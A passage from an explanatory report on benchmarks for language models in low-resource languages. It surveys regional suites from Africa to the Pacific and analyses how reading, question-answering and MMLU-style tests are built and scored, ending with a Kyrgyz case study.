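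The results by language show how much of the gap between languages is due to training data. Before the extra training, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 59 in Swahili and 31 in Kinyarwanda. Afterwards it averaged 73 and 61, which narrowed the gap from 28 points to 12.

Languages outside the training data gained almost nothing. Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, on the same 20 languages, with extra code and mathematics. It reached 58.3 in those languages but averaged only 32.0 in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, slightly below its score in those five before training. When they added text in 30 more languages, including those five, the average for the five rose to 48.6 and the original 20 stayed at 58.3. This is encouraging for anyone training a model, because the languages at the bottom of the IrokoBench table improved quickly once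 a model was trained on some text in them.

Single-task tests of 2026's commercial models give some idea of progress. *AfrIFact* (2026) tests whether models can check claims against evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 98 in English and averaged 82 in ten African languages, ranging from 71 in Swahili to 90 in Amharic. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tests scientific translation in six African languages. Gemini 3.1 averaged 55.6, compared with 51.9 for GPT-4o and 49.6 for Gemini 1.5 in the same set-up.

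*AfriSUD* (2026) tests grammar in nine languages. One of its measures is the share of words that a model links to the right governing word, such as an object to its verb. With one example in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70% right, GPT-5.2 got 57% and GPT-4o got 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's third-highest score was in Wolof, ahead of Hausa and Yoruba. The rankings in both *AfrIFact* and *AfriSUD* differ from the usual one, in which Swahili leads and Wolof trails. The texts may differ in difficulty between languages, but it is still risky to assume that a language will rank the same on another task.

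### South Asia

IndicGenBench, which Google researchers released in 2024, covers more South Asian languages than any other suite. It tests whether a model can write summaries, translations and answers to questions in them, and most of its items are human translations. Its 29 languages are a small share of the region's total, which Marivate puts at roughly 800 and *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban* (Poria and Huang, 2025) puts at more than 650. The latter, a survey of research since 2020, also lists the lack of standardised benchmarks among the region's main problems.

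IndicParam covers some languages that larger projects leave out. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, many of them in languages such as Maithili, Santali, Bodo and Dogri, which are official languages of India with little text online.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions that test knowledge of Indian life across ten subjects, including food, law, literature and religion. The 261 contributing experts include a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies temples in Odisha. They wrote the questions directly in each of the benchmark's languages, with an English translation and an ideal answer for each question.

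The experts also wrote a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and an answer that earns 6 out of 10 possible points scores 60%. Unlike multiple-choice tests, rubrics can be used to grade open-ended answers, but the scores then depend on how well the grading model reads languages such as Odia.

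OpenAI also filtered the questions. It tried each one on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and in some cases GPT-5) and kept only those that most of the models answered badly, so scores are low by design. Parameter, a news site, reported that GPT-5 scored below 40%, and figures for 2026 models are hard to find. A score of 40% on IndQA is not comparable with 40% on a test without this filter. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may also put its models at a disadvantage against those of other companies.

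IndQA also cannot show which Indian language a model handles worst, because the questions differ from one language to the next. OpenAI warns against using it to compare languages and plans to use it to track how its own models improve over time. If the questions were spread evenly across languages and subjects, each language would have about 190, or 19 per subject.

IndQA covers ten of India's 22 official languages, plus English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. It omits the other 12 official languages, including Urdu, Assamese and Nepali. The ten it includes each have tens of millions of speakers and already had several tests, so IndQA adds depth only for languages that were already covered.

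Outside the official languages, testing depends on small projects, several of which appear in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). One team released test sets for nine languages of north-eastern India, including Pnar, for which it had only 1,002 sentences. Another wrote its own test for Tulu, which has over two million speakers in southern India. In the same volume, Roumak Das reports a 100-item test for Kamtapuri, a language of northern Bengal that shares a script and much of its vocabulary with Bengali.

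Das's findings are a good reason to test such languages separately. Models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 translated Kamtapuri correctly up to 88% of the time. When they had to write it without examples, they never produced the grammatical forms that set it apart from Bengali. Five examples in the prompt raised the rate to only 10%, and the models kept replacing Kamtapuri words with Bengali ones. On a comparable set in standard Bengali, they scored above 96%. A test of understanding alone would have overstated how well the models knew Kamtapuri.

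### Southeast Asia

SEA-HELM is the regional suite with the clearest record of maintenance. AI Singapore, a national research programme, developed it with Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) describe its five parts in *SEA-HELM*. The first contains standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, and the second tests chatbot skills, such as following instructions and holding a conversation. The other three cover linguistics (including grammar), local culture, and safety. The safety part is particularly useful because few suites for low-resource languages test safety.

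SEA-HELM first covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. In the slides *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard*, Ngui (2025) listed Burmese and Malay as coming next and invited people to contribute tests in Khmer and Lao. The project had added all four languages by January 2026, according to the changelog on its page, *SEA HELM*. Lao started with five tasks and Khmer with three, so scores in these two languages cover much less than those in Thai. The same update added tests of general knowledge and tests with images.

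The team has also improved its scoring and now runs each model eight times, since a model can give different answers to the same question. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the September report on AI Singapore's own models, explains that the suite adjusts each result for the score that random guessing would get. It then averages the results by task, skill and language, and finally across the region. Native speakers help at every stage of building a dataset. The prompts are in the language under test, whereas one of IrokoBench's prompts had instructions in English.

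AI Singapore both runs the suite and trains models that compete on it, including SEA-LION. This is common in the field, and the public leaderboard shows results by task, but a developer comparing SEA-LION with a rival model should look for other evidence too.

Neither the original five languages nor the four added in January 2026 include Javanese or Sundanese, which tens of millions of Indonesians speak. According to Marivate, SEACrowd, a large collaborative effort to gather the region's datasets, covers 36 of an estimated 1,300 indigenous languages.

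### Europe

Most European suites cover a single national language. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including HuLu for Hungarian, SloBENCH for Slovenian and BenCzechMark for Czech. BenCzechMark has 50 tasks, 14 of them created from scratch, and only 10% of its items are machine translations. Many African and Asian languages with far more speakers than Czech have nothing comparable.

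The Iberian peninsula has two suites, IberBench and IberoBench. IberBench covers 22 types of task, including some that matter to industry. IberoBench has 62 tasks in Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Its team built several of these tasks from native text and accepted existing datasets only if they met strict quality criteria.

The Basque part of IberoBench includes questions from Basque language exams and public-service exams, reading comprehension and trivia, all originally written in Basque. It also includes Basque translations of well-known English test sets for mathematics and common sense, so developers can test a model on both original and translated questions. Vintar and colleagues also mention BertaQA, a separate test of knowledge about Basque culture. Basque has under a million speakers, far fewer than Ewe or Wolof.

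EuroEval is the main suite for northern Europe. Smart started it in 2023 as ScandEval, a leaderboard for Danish, Swedish and Norwegian. It now also covers Icelandic, Faroese, Finnish, the Baltic languages, and larger languages such as German and French. The tasks include judging sentiment, spotting names, telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, and answering questions about a passage. Faroese, with fewer than 100,000 speakers, is among the smallest languages in any regional suite.

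Dialects and languages that no state supports get the least attention. One exception is DIALECT-COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in four standard South Slavic languages and three dialects. Vintar and colleagues report that the best commercial models score only about halfway between chance and a perfect score on the dialects. They call for a European registry of benchmarks because nobody has a complete list.

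### China's minority languages, the Americas and the Pacific

MiLiC-Eval, which researchers at Peking University released in 2025, covers Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian in nine tasks. FLORES also includes Kazakh and Mongolian, but in Cyrillic, the script used in Kazakhstan and Mongolia. In China, Kazakh speakers write in an Arabic script and Mongolian speakers in the traditional vertical one. A model can do well in one script and fail in the other, so speakers in China need their own test. MiLiC-Eval does not cover Zhuang, which has millions of speakers in southern China.

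AmericasNLI tests inference in ten indigenous languages, using sentences translated from Spanish. FLORES and SIB-200 add translation and topic tests for three of them, Quechua, Guarani and Aymara. Most of the other seven, such as Bribri and Shipibo-Konibo, have little beyond this inference test and the translation contests run by the AmericasNLP research community. Marivate estimates that benchmarks cover fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 indigenous languages in the Americas.

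A developer who wanted a suite for a Pacific language would have to combine separate benchmarks. This is possible for Māori, which is included in FLORES, SIB-200, Belebele, MultiWikiQA and the shortened MMLU from *BYOL*. All but MultiWikiQA began as English text, and none of the five tests what a model knows about New Zealand from a Māori point of view. Samoan has no Belebele or MMLU, and Tongan has little besides MultiWikiQA. Most of the region's other languages have no benchmarks to combine.

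## How do the reading, question-answering and MMLU-style tests work?

Most suites reuse the same few kinds of test. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that question answering and knowledge questions dominate in every region of the world. The tests differ mainly in where the model finds the answer. A reading test includes a text that contains the answer, so a model that gets it wrong has probably not understood the language. In an MMLU-style exam, the model has only what it learned in training, so it may have understood every word of a question it got wrong and just lacked the fact.

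### Belebele: one reading test in 122 versions

A Belebele item has a passage of about 80 words, a question and four options. One passage says that insects were the first animals to fly, which helped them escape enemies and find food and mates. It adds that most insects can fold their wings back, which lets them hide in small places. The model must choose what folding the wings back increases from food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so the model has to work out that hiding spaces is the option linked to folded wings.

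For *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) hired a language-services company to write questions in English that require no outside knowledge or long chain of reasoning. People fluent in both languages then translated the questions and options, using the existing FLORES translation of the passage to match its wording. A second person checked each translation, and nobody used machine translation. Four members of the team tried about 30 of the English questions each and got 97.6% right, so a fluent reader should come close to full marks. The test measures whether a model can follow a few sentences of news or encyclopedia prose, but not whether it can write the language.

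As in IrokoBench, Belebele's questions are the same in every language, so testers can compare scores across languages. In 2023 Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose training text was almost 90% English, got 90.9% right in English but averaged 48.0% across all 122 versions. The gap can't be due to harder subject matter in the other languages. Testers can also mix languages, for example by pairing an Amharic passage with an English question, to see whether a model has trouble with the passage or the question. This works even for some languages without a Belebele version, because FLORES has passages in 83 more languages. For example, a tester could ask the English questions about the Samoan text.

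Belebele also includes seven languages in two scripts each. Five of them, Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali and Sinhala, appear in Latin letters as well as their usual scripts, because many people type them that way online. Most of the models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested did worse on the Latin versions.

These comparisons depend on the quality of the translations. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that translationese may make the task differ between languages, and their translators found errors in the FLORES passages, especially in lower-resource languages. The paper itself has a similar mistake where it prints the insect passage in four languages. The second Khmer question is about the Australian government and the Kyoto climate agreement, but its answer options belong to a question about insects. The mistake may be only in the illustration. If it were in the data, a team that didn't read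 Khmer could easily miss it, and no model could answer the question except by luck.

Testers also run Belebele in different ways, which makes published scores hard to compare. In 2023, Bandarkar and colleagues gave chat models instructions in English and asked for the letter or number of the answer. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) used no English. Its prompts had three solved examples and no option labels, and the model had to write out the option it chose.

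### Why matching words can be enough

Readers can answer some test questions without understanding the passage. Given the invented sentence "In 1962, Tarn Osk blorped the last gavid" and the question "Who blorped the last gavid?", anyone can answer "Tarn Osk" without knowing what a gavid is. A program can do the same in a language it has barely seen by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and copying the part that is left over. Reading tests are open to this shortcut when the question writer had the passage in view, because people tend to reuse words they have just read.

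*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) measured how many words a question shared with the text around its answer. In XQuAD, a translated reading test whose question writers had seen the passage, the average was 1.52 words in English and 1.13 in Russian. In TyDi QA, whose question writers had not seen the answer, it was 0.38 in English and 0.16 in Russian.

Grammar also affects how well the word-matching shortcut works. For example, the Russian words for Uranus and Earth have different endings in a question about how far apart the planets are than in the sentence that answers it, so a program that looks for identical words would miss both. A test that a model can pass by matching words in English may require more reading comprehension in Russian, Finnish or Swahili.

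Belebele's team tried to remove clues that give away the answer. The wrong options are plausible and often come from the passage, and in the final round the team discarded about 20% of the questions after automatic checks for giveaways. They then trained a simple program that used only which words appeared in each item, not their order. It got 28% right, barely above the 25% expected by chance, whereas the same method got 44% on MCTest, an older English test. Most passages and questions in other tests have not been checked this way.

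### MultiWikiQA: questions written by a model

To produce the questions in MultiWikiQA, Smart gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a Wikipedia article and asked for two to ten questions in the article's language, each with a short answer. The answers had to appear word for word in the article, and a program discarded any that didn't. Gemini then reworded each question without seeing the article, so that the answer would be harder to find by matching words between the question and the article.

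The model under test receives the article and the question, and must reply with the answer. Scoring usually relies on a measure called F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Let *P* be the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and *R* the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct answer is "49,800 people" and the model replies "49,800", precision (*P*) is 1, recall (*R*) is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives the same reply a score of 0. Both measures can also mark a correct answer as wrong because a word has a different ending, which is partly why Bandarkar and colleagues chose multiple choice for Belebele.

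Questions written by a model cost little to produce, but their quality depends on how well the model writes the language. Smart recruited 156 volunteers to rate the questions in 30 languages from one star (not natural at all) to three (natural). The average rating was above two in every language, including Faroese, Bashkir and Udmurt, which each have under a million native speakers. The volunteers rated only fluency. They were told to ignore whether a question could be answered, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. A model that rewords a question without seeing the article could easily change its meaning. In the other 270 or so languages, no speaker checked even the fluency.

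The questions probably also differ from what people would ask, because Gemini saw the answer while writing the question and had to supply the shortest possible answer from the article, which favours names, dates and numbers. Mistral Small 3.1 did best of the six models Smart tested, averaging 55.8 across the 261 languages with enough data. A low score for one language could mean that the model reads it badly, that the questions are faulty, or both.

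### TyDi QA and AfriQA: questions people wanted answered

Clark and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach for TyDi QA, which covers 11 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Native speakers read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question it brought to mind, as long as they didn't know the answer and the excerpt didn't contain it. Someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask which disease Steve Jobs died of. One Bengali speaker asked what sapodilla, a tropical fruit, tastes like, a question an English test would be unlikely to include.

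The team then searched Wikipedia in the same language and took the top article. Other annotators marked the paragraph that answered the question and the shortest phrase that answered it, or recorded that the article had no answer. In Arabic, 76% of the questions had a paragraph that answered them, compared with 24% in Swahili, where the articles were about a third as long. In the main version of the test, the model gets the whole article and must also recognise when there is no answer. A simpler version supplies only the right paragraph and leaves out the unanswerable questions.

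People disagree about the best short answer to a question, so when the TyDi QA team scored one annotator against two others, the average F1 was only 70. A model that scores 70 may therefore be doing about as well as a person. TyDi QA scores in different languages are also not comparable, because each language has its own questions, as in IndQA.

*AfriQA* (Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to ten African languages, several of which have very little text that could contain an answer. Teams of two to six native speakers wrote 12,239 questions. Fon and Bemba had no Wikipedia, so speakers of those languages worked from French and English articles about Benin and Zambia. Team members translated the questions into English, or into French for Fon and Wolof, searched Wikipedia in that language, marked any answer they found and translated it back. They found no answer to 27%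 of the questions overall and 41% of those in Bemba.

One Bemba question is about how many people fit in Zambia's Mwanawasa Stadium. A tester can use it in three ways:

- **With the paragraph supplied.** The model gets an English paragraph which includes the capacity, 49,800. It must understand the Bemba question and read English.
- **With a search.** The model must first find the right paragraph among all of English Wikipedia, so a wrong answer may be the fault of the search.
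- **From memory.** The model gets only the question. It must understand Bemba and also know a fact that few of its training texts are likely to mention.

Ojo and colleagues use the first of these in AfroBench, with the question in an African language and the paragraph in English or French. The Bemba question contains the name "Mwanawasa stadium", and the paragraph has only one number. A model that recognised the name and guessed that the question was about a quantity would answer correctly. Even a model that fully understood the question would not show that it could read a paragraph of Bemba.

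Still, the questions themselves were hard for the models of 2023. Ogundepo and colleagues gave mT5, a small Google model, the right paragraphs and asked it each question in the original African language and in a human translation. Its average F1 was 17.6 on the original questions and 54.5 on the translations. For Bemba, the scores were 2.9 and 48.8. The paragraphs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the language of the question.

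| Test | Who wrote the questions | Text supplied | What the model returns | Same items in every language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | People, in English; others translated them | Short passage | One of four options | Yes |
| MultiWikiQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wikipedia article | Words from the article | No |
| TyDi QA | Native speakers | Article or paragraph | Words from the text, yes, no or no answer | No |
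| AfriQA | Native speakers | English or French paragraph | Words from the paragraph, or a translation of them | No |

### Translating the English exam

MMLU-style tests leave out the supplied text, so what a model needs to know depends on where the questions came from.

The quickest way to build such a test is to translate the English one. For OpenAI's MMMLU, professional translators translated MMLU into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. MMLU-ProX is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder English exam, and has 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Language models translated the questions and experts reviewed them. A small team can translate fewer questions. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) used 112 translated and human-edited questions to test models in Latvian and Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. With so few questions, a score has a margin of error of about nine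 points.

Global-MMLU covers the most languages, 42 including English, with about 14,000 questions in each. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, first translated the whole exam into 41 languages with Google Translate. They chose it over a language model partly because models tend to favour their own output, which could have distorted later tests. Paid professionals then edited translations in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers edited those in 11 other languages, including Amharic, Sinhala and Telugu. For ten more languages, the team used OpenAI's professional translations. The remaining 16 have only machine translation.

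Native speakers changed 7,565 of the translations they reviewed, or 37%. They therefore reviewed about 20,500, roughly a tenth of the questions in those 15 languages. If the unreviewed questions had problems at a similar rate, tens of thousands of them would still need editing.

Translations into the languages with the least data got the least checking. Singh and colleagues class 13 of the languages as low-resource, and in eight of those (Hausa, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Shona and Somali) the test is entirely machine-translated. A developer could easily miss this, because Cohere, the company that led the project, describes the test on its *Global MMLU* web page as a human-verified benchmark covering 42 languages. The team also offers a shorter edition with 400 questions in each of 15 languages, all translated or edited by people.

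Global-MMLU's most useful addition is a set of labels showing which questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, so that testers can report a model's scores on those questions and the rest separately. About 200 people labeled 2,850 of the English questions, 50 per subject. At least three people reviewed each question, and the majority decided. They marked 28% of the questions, including over 80% of those in high-school US history but only about 3% of those in science and technology. Of the questions that depended on a culture, 86.5% depended on a Western one.

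### Collecting local exams

A team can instead start from questions originally written in the language for its speakers. IndoMMLU for Indonesian, KazMMLU for Kazakh, and MILU for languages of India all draw on local school material or exams. TUMLU does much the same for the Turkic languages, and KyrgyzMMLU is an exam originally written in Kyrgyz.

*UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how such a test is built. Urdu has more than 230 million speakers but before this had no broad native exam of this kind. The team started with public exam papers from grades 9 to 12 in Pakistan and websites where pupils practise for these exams.

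The exam papers were PDFs with many different layouts. The team turned them into images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the pages with Urdu multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash then transcribed the questions, with instructions to drop anything unreadable instead of guessing. The team also removed duplicates and questions with missing or malformed options.

The papers had no answer keys, so 17 people, 16 of them native speakers, supplied the answers. Two of them answered each question separately, and the team kept a question only if both chose the same option and neither marked it as faulty or uncertain. Of 17,565 questions, 14,459 passed, and 12,759 remained after the team removed further duplicates. Another 13,630 questions came from the websites, which already had answers. The finished test has 26,389 questions in 26 subjects, from physics and economics to Urdu literature and Islamic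 studies.

The agreement rule removes faulty questions, but it probably also makes the test easier. The two annotators chose different answers to 1,611 questions, and some of those questions may have been good but hard. One website, Ustad 360, supplied 42% of the questions, and the test relies heavily on the Pakistani curriculum. Indian schools that teach in Urdu may cover different history and literature.

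*GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026) has 21,805 questions in 45 subjects, including driving rules and safety at sea. The team used Claude models to repair garbled text from scanned papers. Native speakers checked all of the roughly 4,400 questions from unofficial sources and found errors in 3.8%. In a final sample of 5% of each subject, about 2% of the questions were faulty. The team has kept 4,948 questions private for a leaderboard, so that developers can't train on them.

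Zhang and colleagues scored open models by the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability, and commercial models by the letter the model wrote. The reported gap between the two groups may therefore be partly due to the difference in scoring.

### Pooling exams from many countries

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) combines local exams from 52 countries in 44 languages. The team worked with native speakers to find school and university exams, professional qualifications such as medical and legal licences, and regional licences such as driving tests. Programs extracted the questions, and native speakers checked them against the original documents, corrected mistakes and removed questions that relied on a picture. This produced 118,606 questions. The team took another 78,637 from existing tests such as ArabicMMLU and TurkishMMLU, for a total of 197,243.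 Because INCLUDE contains questions from ArabicMMLU, a model's scores on the two are not independent evidence.

The team also labelled each exam by how much it depended on its region. Of the questions, 34.4% are the same everywhere, such as those in mathematics. Another 18.8% depend on local laws or procedures, and 16.4% on culture or history. The remaining 30.4% might need some local context, such as those about business practice. To save work, the team labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so a general question in a history exam counts as cultural.

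Running all 197,243 questions on GPT-4o cost more than $1,000, so most testers will use one of the two shorter editions. INCLUDE-BASE has up to 550 questions per language, 500 from regional subjects and 50 from science and mathematics, which is a very different mix from the full set. All its questions have four options, because the team left out questions with fewer and deleted wrong options from questions with more. GPT-4o scored about 77% on it in 2024, with five worked examples in the prompt.

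Pooling makes it easy to test many languages in one format, but the questions may not be equivalent across languages. One language's part may consist mainly of driving tests and another's of medical exams.

### Three questions, three kinds of exam

Global-MMLU, GreekMMLU and INCLUDE all cover Greek, so comparing them can show how the choice of exam affects what a test measures. The three questions in the table are invented, and the model sees each one in Greek.

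| Question | Translated exam (Global-MMLU) | Local exams (GreekMMLU) | Pooled exams (INCLUDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 1863 document declared enslaved people in the Confederate states free? | Typical | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| In which year did the Greek War of Independence begin? | Unlikely | Typical | Typical, labelled as cultural |
| What is the unit of force? | Typical | Typical | Typical, but rare in the short edition |

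To answer the American question, a model has to read Greek and recall a fact that it probably learned from English text. Few Greek users will ever ask it. But the question also exists in English, so if the model gets it right in English and wrong in Greek, the cause is either the model's Greek or the translation.

The Greek history question is much closer to what a Greek school pupil might ask, and a model is more likely to have learned the answer from Greek text. If the model gets it wrong, the tester would have to translate the question into English and try again to find out whether the model lacked the fact or misread the question.

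The physics question tests the model's Greek the least. The answer, the newton, is the same everywhere, and a model that recognised only the word for "force" could choose it. IrokoBench has the same weakness, since its elementary mathematics questions made GPT-4o look partly competent in Ewe.

Scores in the same subject can also differ between exams. Tabassum and colleagues compared physics in UrduMMLU with physics in the Urdu version of MMLU-ProX, whose questions they cut to four options. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 96% on UrduMMLU and 80% on MMLU-ProX. UrduMMLU's questions are at school level, while MMLU-ProX's come from an exam designed to be hard, so the gap doesn't show which of them tests Urdu better. Finding out whether a translated score can stand in for a native one would require matched questions.

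### What models scored on UrduMMLU in 2026

Tabassum and colleagues tested 30 models, from small open ones to commercial systems of early 2026. These are some of the results, in percent, for prompts with instructions in Urdu and no worked examples. Chance level is 25%.

| Model | Science and maths | Humanities | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.8 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.1 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
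| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 74.3 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 72.9 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 97.4 | 67.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 93.9 | 63.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (open) | 91.1 | 55.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 46.5 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| Qalb 1.0 8B (open, tuned for Urdu) | 30.6 | 31.4 | 31.5 |

The five strongest models all score 96% to 98% in science, but their humanities scores span 18 points. Humanities questions, mainly on Urdu language, Urdu literature and Islamic studies, make up 42% of the test and science questions only 19%, so the overall score depends heavily on this mix. With more physics questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have scored much closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

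The humanities gap is probably due in part to training data, since science in Urdu overlaps with what models learn from English text, while Urdu poetry doesn't. Tabassum and colleagues point out that the humanities questions may also be harder or have more mistakes in their answer keys, and that their study design can't separate these causes.

Small changes to the prompt made little difference. For most models that followed the answer format, switching the instructions from Urdu to English changed the score by less than a point. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the average score of four open models by about 2.5 points.

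Some models failed because they didn't answer in a usable form. When the instructions were in Urdu, the scoring program couldn't read 74% of the replies from BLOOMZ-3B, an older multilingual model. The model scored 7.4% overall, far below chance, but 28.7% on the replies the program could read. A model can score below chance if it doesn't always pick one of the options.

Qalb, a model tuned for Urdu, gave unusable replies 11% of the time and scored 12 points below Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size. Alif, another 8-billion-parameter model tuned for Urdu, scored slightly lower than Qalb, at 28.6%. Unusable replies explain only part of these low scores, because both models scored only about 35% even with English instructions, when almost all of their replies were readable.

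## What does a full suite for one language show? The Kyrgyz case

Kyrgyz is a Turkic language spoken by about four million people in Kyrgyzstan, and it is in class 1 on the 2020 scale. Until 2025, anyone testing a model in Kyrgyz had to rely mostly on translated questions. Belebele and Singh and colleagues' Global-MMLU both have Kyrgyz versions, but no human edited the Global-MMLU version. *TUMLU* (2025) has native school questions in eight Turkic languages, but not in Kyrgyz.

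*KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a suite with a native exam, a native reading test and edited translations of four English benchmarks. It reports scores for 26 models in enough detail to check what each test measures. Some scores reflect how well a model knows Kyrgyz, while others reflect guessing or a failure to answer in the format the scoring program expected.

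The team also believes it was the first to base a test on central state exams in a low-resource Turkic language. The claim is true only if read narrowly, because *KazMMLU* (Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) had already included exam-style questions in Kazakh.

### Two native tests and four translated ones

| Test | Items | Origin | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| KyrgyzMMLU | 7,977 | State exam material | Answers school and medical questions |
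| KyrgyzRC | 400 | Written by Kyrgyz students | Answers a question on a short passage |
| WinoGrande | 5,590 | Translated | Decides which of two nouns fills a gap |
| BoolQ | 12,700 | Translated | Answers yes or no about a passage |
| HellaSwag | 59,950 | Translated | Chooses the most sensible end to a scene |
| TruthfulQA | 823 | Translated | Picks the true answer over a common misconception |

The sizes of the translated sets come from the dataset's page, Mozilla Data Collective's *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2025).

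KyrgyzMMLU draws on material for the General Republican Testing, the university entrance exam that Kyrgyz school leavers have taken since 2002. A department of the education ministry supplied the questions. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology make up 65% of them, and Kyrgyz history, literature and language make up another 25%. The rest cover geography and medicine.

One question asks how much Askar will pay to send 600 soms (the Kyrgyz currency) by post if the fee is 10%. The options are 6, 10, 60, 100 and 160, and the answer is 60. With five options, random guessing would be right 20% of the time instead of the usual 25%. A history question asks what began the breakdown of communal society in the Neolithic. The options include the rise of social inequality, but the correct answer is the appearance of metal tools. That answer looks like the Marxist account of prehistory that Soviet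 schools taught, and a model trained on English archaeology books might choose differently.

Nineteen students of computational linguistics, all native speakers, wrote KyrgyzRC as part of a university course. Each wrote 100 questions on passages from the Kyrgyz Wikipedia, national news, Kyrgyz literature and school mathematics. Each passage has two to five sentences, and each question has four options. Four supervisors, one for each type of text, checked the answers and the wrong options, and a professional linguist then reviewed the whole set. Nobody answered the questions independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree on the right option.

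According to a Wikipedia passage, the Yenisei Kyrgyz state was called the Great Kyrgyz Khaganate when it was powerful in the 9th century, defeated the Uyghurs in 840, and lasted until 924. The question is in which century the khaganate was powerful, and the options are the 9th, 8th, 10th and 7th. In Kyrgyz, much of the question repeats the passage's first sentence word for word, and the 9th is the only option that appears in the passage, so matching words would be enough to answer it.

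For the translated tests, the team had Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each translate every item and compared the two versions. One student then edited the item, another checked it, and the team spot-checked 10% of the results, partly by translating them back into English. The four translated tests have about 79,000 items in total. If the 19 students shared the work evenly, each edited about 4,200 items and checked as many again. At a minute per item, that would take each student almost 140 hours, so the students probably gave many items only a quick look.

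### How the team ran the models

The team ran 14 small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, on the full suite. It tested 12 larger models through online services and, to save money, gave them only 100 random questions from each subject, type of passage and translated test, or 1,700 in total. The paper calls these 12 proprietary, although some, such as DeepSeek V3.2, are open. Both groups answered the same reading questions because KyrgyzRC has only 100 per type of passage.

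Turatali and colleagues tested each model without examples (zero-shot) and again with five solved examples in the prompt, or ten for HellaSwag (few-shot). A program then searched the model's reply for its answer. The instructions were in Kyrgyz and required the number of the correct option. But the options have letters in the printed zero-shot prompt, while in the few-shot prompts they are numbered from 0. The zero-shot prompt therefore leaves unclear whether the answer for the second option should be its letter, 1 or 2. Turatali and colleagues argue that any difference between the two settings must come from the models because the procedure was identical, but the printed prompts label the options differently, which may also have affected the scores.

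These are some of the zero-shot scores, in percent. The last row has the score for guessing or, for BoolQ, for always answering "yes".

| Model | KyrgyzMMLU | KyrgyzRC | BoolQ | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66.8 | 94.8 | 95 | 77 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 88 | 79 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 64.0 | 90.0 | 84 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 75.2 | 50.3 | 26.6 | 50.6 |
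| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 71.8 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 24.6 | 50.6 |
| No understanding | 20 to 25 | 25 | 62 | 25 | 50 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average of all 26 models, at 74.8%, but the averages for the open models and the larger models are not comparable. For the open models, each of the six tests counts equally. For the larger models, the nine KyrgyzMMLU subjects and four types of passage each count as much as a whole translated test, so KyrgyzMMLU makes up more than half of the average. DeepSeek V3.2 comes second on that basis, but it would fall to fourth, behind GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, if the six tests counted equally.

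### What the native tests measure

Qwen3 8B was the best open model on KyrgyzMMLU, with 32.1%. It scored 75.9% on 17 similar MMLU subjects in English. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about two thirds in English and 10% to 15% in Kyrgyz, depending on whether the Kyrgyz questions have four options or five. The Kyrgyz questions are not translations of the English ones, so they may be harder.

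The 32.1% score understates the model's knowledge. Five examples in the prompt, which mainly show a model how to answer, raised its chemistry score from 27% to 49% and its geography score from 32% to 51%. Its Kyrgyz literature score rose only from 30% to 33%, which suggests that it had very little knowledge of that subject.

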